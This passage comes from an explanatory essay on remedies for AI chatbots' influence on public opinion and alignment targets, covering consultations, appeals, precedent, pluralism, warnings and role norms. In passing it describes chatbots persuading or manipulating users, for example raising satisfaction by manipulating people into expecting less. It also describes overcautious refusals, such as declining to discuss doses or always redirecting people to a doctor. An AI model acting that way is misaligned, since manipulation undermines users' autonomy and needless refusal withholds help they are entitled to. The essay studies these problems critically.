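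People who have never opened a chatbot may still read a journalist or listen to a teacher who uses one every day. Tomašev and colleagues show why this indirect influence matters. When they locked a tenth of a simulated population into outdated values, the whole population's ability to keep up with change fell by about a tenth in a random social network. The drop was much larger in a network with a few highly connected members when those members were among the ones locked in. Comparing whole towns would keep conversations between neighbours within one group, but national news would still reach every town. Panels are therefore most valuable if they start before nearly everyone is exposed, because a later survey can't recreate a baseline that was never recorded.

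Even with a good estimate, a developer still has to decide which number to follow. Subtracting the 4 points from 60 per cent suggests that 56 per cent of the chatbot users would have supported referrals without AI. But if the chatbot changed users' minds by giving them accurate information about missed diagnoses, the developer has more reason to follow the 60 per cent.

### Who runs the consultation

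In the consultations described earlier, the companies decided what to do with the results. An independent body could instead choose the questions, recruit the participants, keep their original answers and commission the comparisons above. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that societies may need to create institutions such as democratic bodies with legitimate authority over AI systems. An independent body would need data on who uses which model and some control over when new models are released. Companies are unlikely to grant either unless a contract or law requires it.

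A body independent of the developer can prevent the company from choosing convenient questions, but it can't ensure that participants' opinions are independent of the company's chatbot, which they may have spent years talking to.

Publishing the rules in advance would limit the company's discretion further. Nothing suggests that Collective Constitutional AI chose its cut-off to get a particular result, but a company could try several cut-offs and keep the constitution it liked best. It couldn't do this if it had already published the formula, the cut-off and the method for turning statements into training material. Outsiders could also repeat the calculation. A rule set in advance will sometimes let in a harmful or unworkable principle, so the body would need a procedure for exceptions and should publish its reasons for each one.

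A right of appeal would let people challenge the model's behaviour between consultations. Patients might argue, for example, that an assistant's refusal to discuss doses doesn't follow from the principle that the public approved. Appeals work best against faults that people can see, so they would be less useful against subtle influence such as the slant of Jakesch and colleagues' writing assistant, which few people noticed. Organised groups would probably appeal more often than others, so the body should treat appeals as reports of possible faults, not as votes.

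### Deciding cases

Whoever judges an appeal has to decide what a principle means. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, suggests doing this the way courts do. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart argued that the words of a law have a core of clear meaning but are unclear at the edges. Judges settle the unclear parts by deciding cases, and each decision guides later ones. Caputo thinks the public could settle the unclear parts of an AI constitution in the same way.

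After people choose a principle such as fairness, a language model would write cases where the principle's meaning is uncertain. Participants would decide each case and explain why, and developers would use these decisions and reasons to guide the model in new situations. This could have settled whether "least scary" was meant to rule out ghost stories. Participants could have considered one case where an adult asks for a frightening story and another where a chatbot frightens someone who didn't ask for one.

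People who disagree about principles can often agree about a case. One participant might allow the ghost story because adults should choose what they read, and another because fiction does no harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. Caputo suggests looking for such agreements by giving cases that involve several principles to people who favour different ones. This would help because the public's 75 principles include no rule for resolving conflicts between them. He also wants some principles to rank above others to protect minorities from majority opinion, but acknowledges that it's unclear how to build such a ranking into a model.

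Recorded cases could also reveal changes that a vote on wording would miss. Suppose 95 per cent of people support truthfulness in both 2027 and 2031, but the share who want an assistant to give only the expert consensus on a disputed medical question falls from 80 to 55 per cent.

Old decisions can entrench old views, so the public also needs a way to overturn those decisions. Caputo points out that when the US Congress passes a law to reverse a court decision, it tells the courts that they extended earlier cases wrongly. Later courts can learn from the correction. He argues that the public should have similar oversight of how models extend its decisions to new situations.

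The hardest part is deciding which similarities between cases matter, since any two cases are alike in countless ways. In existing work on this method, experts pick a feature such as the user's age. A language model then rewrites the case with users of different ages, and researchers look for the point where people's decisions change. Caputo objects that this leaves out concerns the experts don't share, and he would rather let the model explore variations without their guidance.

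That would give AI more control over the questions the public considers. If the model never wrote a case about privacy, people could not set a precedent on it. Letting participants submit cases, as Polis let its participants submit statements, would reduce this problem. Caputo acknowledges that his proposals still need experimental tests.

### Limiting the influence

Developers can also try to influence people less. For example, they might require a chatbot to present the main positions on a contested political question fairly and not to volunteer its own.

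Such a rule could require chatbots to treat both sides equally or to be equally persuasive for each. Chen and colleagues' second experiment suggests that average opinion can shift even when chatbots argue equally often for both sides. Requiring equal persuasiveness might prevent that, but a chatbot could comply only by weakening the more persuasive case, which would be a mistake if that case had better evidence.

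Someone also has to decide which questions are contested. If a question counts as contested only when the public is divided on it, a chatbot that had persuaded nearly everyone of one answer would no longer have to be even-handed about it.

Another option is to offer people a wider range of views. Tomašev and colleagues draw on earlier work that distinguishes three ways to do this:

- *Overton pluralism*: the model presents the range of reasonable answers.
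- *Steerable pluralism*: users can direct the model to reflect a particular perspective.
- *Distributional pluralism*: the model gives different answers in the same proportions as the public does.

Presenting a range of answers gives people reasons to revise their views in more than one direction. A steerable model can accommodate differences between communities, but people may choose to hear only what they already believe. Distributional pluralism, in which a model's answers match the spread of public opinion, could reinforce earlier influence. If AI had raised support for a proposal from 60 to 70 per cent, the model's answers would favour it 70 per cent of the time.

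Having many AI companies doesn't guarantee a variety of influences either. The six models that Hewitt and colleagues tested came from different companies but had very similar effects on opinion. To check for variety, an independent body would have to compare how models change people's views instead of counting the companies that make them.

### Warning users

Warnings take less effort, and some experimental evidence suggests they work. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested them on 3,208 Americans. The general warning told people that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. Participants then talked with a model instructed to change their minds, as did a control group that saw no warning.

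In the first study, 1,992 people discussed housing with GPT-4.1. The warning reduced the change in their views by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.9. In the second study, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political topics with Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced the change by 3.2 points, which was just short of statistical significance. A warning that also included which side the model would argue for reduced it by 3.5 points, which was not significantly more than the general warning did.

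Across both studies, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced attitude change by 48 per cent, with a range of 37 to 60. Trust in generative AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could be due to chance.

The 48 per cent figure is imprecise. When Orchinik and Rand combined the results in points instead of percentages, the reduction was 2.1 points, about a quarter of the 8.4 points that people moved on average without a warning. The two averages can differ because they weight the individual results differently. The 8.4 figure is also very uncertain, with a range of 0.5 to 16.3.

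The model also argued against most participants' initial opinions. People who first give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again, even if nobody has persuaded them. The change in participants' answers can therefore include movement that persuasion didn't cause, as Orchinik and Rand acknowledge, although the comparison between people with and without a warning is sound. For example, if people moved 10 points but would have moved 2 without persuasion, a warning that reduced the movement by 4 points would remove 40 per cent of the movement but half of the persuasion.

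Halving AI's influence could greatly reduce the total shift in opinion over repeated retraining. In the earlier example with an anchor, a bias of 2 points per round and a pull of 0.9 eventually raised support by 20 points. If warnings halved both, support would eventually rise by 1 / (1 − 0.45), or about 1.8 points. But if people started each round from their latest opinion, warnings would only slow the drift from 2 points per round to 1.

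The effect might not last in everyday use. Participants saw the warning just before a single conversation, and people who saw the same notice every day might stop reading it. A warning could also make people discount good information. Ana might ignore accurate news about shops in similar towns because she had read a notice that chatbots can be one-sided. Orchinik and Rand say future work should look for ways to preserve the benefits of accurate AI. Their paper has not yet gone through peer review.

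### Norms for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes the larger change of treating people's preferences as evidence about the target instead of as the target itself. Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers show what they would enjoy, but not whether the model should generate the stories. The paper suggests that copyright holders might reasonably have a veto.

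On this view, an AI system should follow the norms that suit its role. For a general-purpose assistant, that means the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, or pretend that a hard choice has an obvious answer. It lets people's values develop without manipulating or restricting them, and it respects the interests of others. The paper argues that RLHF already does something similar when annotators judge which answer is more helpful or truthful. They are applying a standard, not necessarily saying which answer they would personally like.

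A chatbot can violate norms of this kind even if its users approve of it. For example, an assistant would violate them if it raised user satisfaction by manipulating people into expecting less.

The people a system affects would negotiate its norms, and the developer should be able to justify those norms to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Different systems could follow different norms, and one that hardly affects anyone except its user would need little agreement from others. If people haven't reached an agreement, the paper suggests using norms they would hypothetically accept. Someone then has to predict what they would accept, and if an AI system makes that prediction, its assumptions become part of the target.

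AI can also shape norms. The paper accepts that norms change, that AI may help people negotiate new ones, and that some norms are oppressive. Professions such as medicine have ethical codes that are much older than chatbots, and patients can appeal to those standards when a medical chatbot falls short. The role of AI assistant is new, so many people will learn what a good assistant does from the assistants they use. If chatbots have always told people with medical questions to see a doctor, people may see this as part of the job, and annotators may then mark a direct answer as a fault. Asking annotators about norms instead of preferences wouldn't reveal that influence.

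The table compares how these remedies affect the three properties.

| Remedy | Convergence | Independence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed constitution | Guaranteed | Protected from later influence | Weakens as circumstances change |
| Scheduled consultation | Slower drift | Steady bias still gets in | Better if urgent facts can get in sooner |
| Continuous updating | Not guaranteed | Most exposed to influence | Follows good and bad changes alike |
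| Exposure comparisons | No direct effect | Measurable while less exposed groups remain | Still needs a judgment about the influence |
| Independent body, published rules and appeals | Little direct effect | Limits the company's control, not its chatbot's influence | Stronger, through fairer procedures |
| Recorded cases | Reveal changes in meaning | Preserve earlier judgments, unless AI chooses the cases | Stronger, through public reasons |
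| Even-handedness and plural models | Uncertain | Less push in one direction | Stronger if people hear good reasons on several sides |
| Warnings | Slower drift | Less influence in short experiments | Less manipulation, but perhaps less learning |
| Role norms | Uncertain | AI can shape the norms too | Can rule out manipulation that users approve of |
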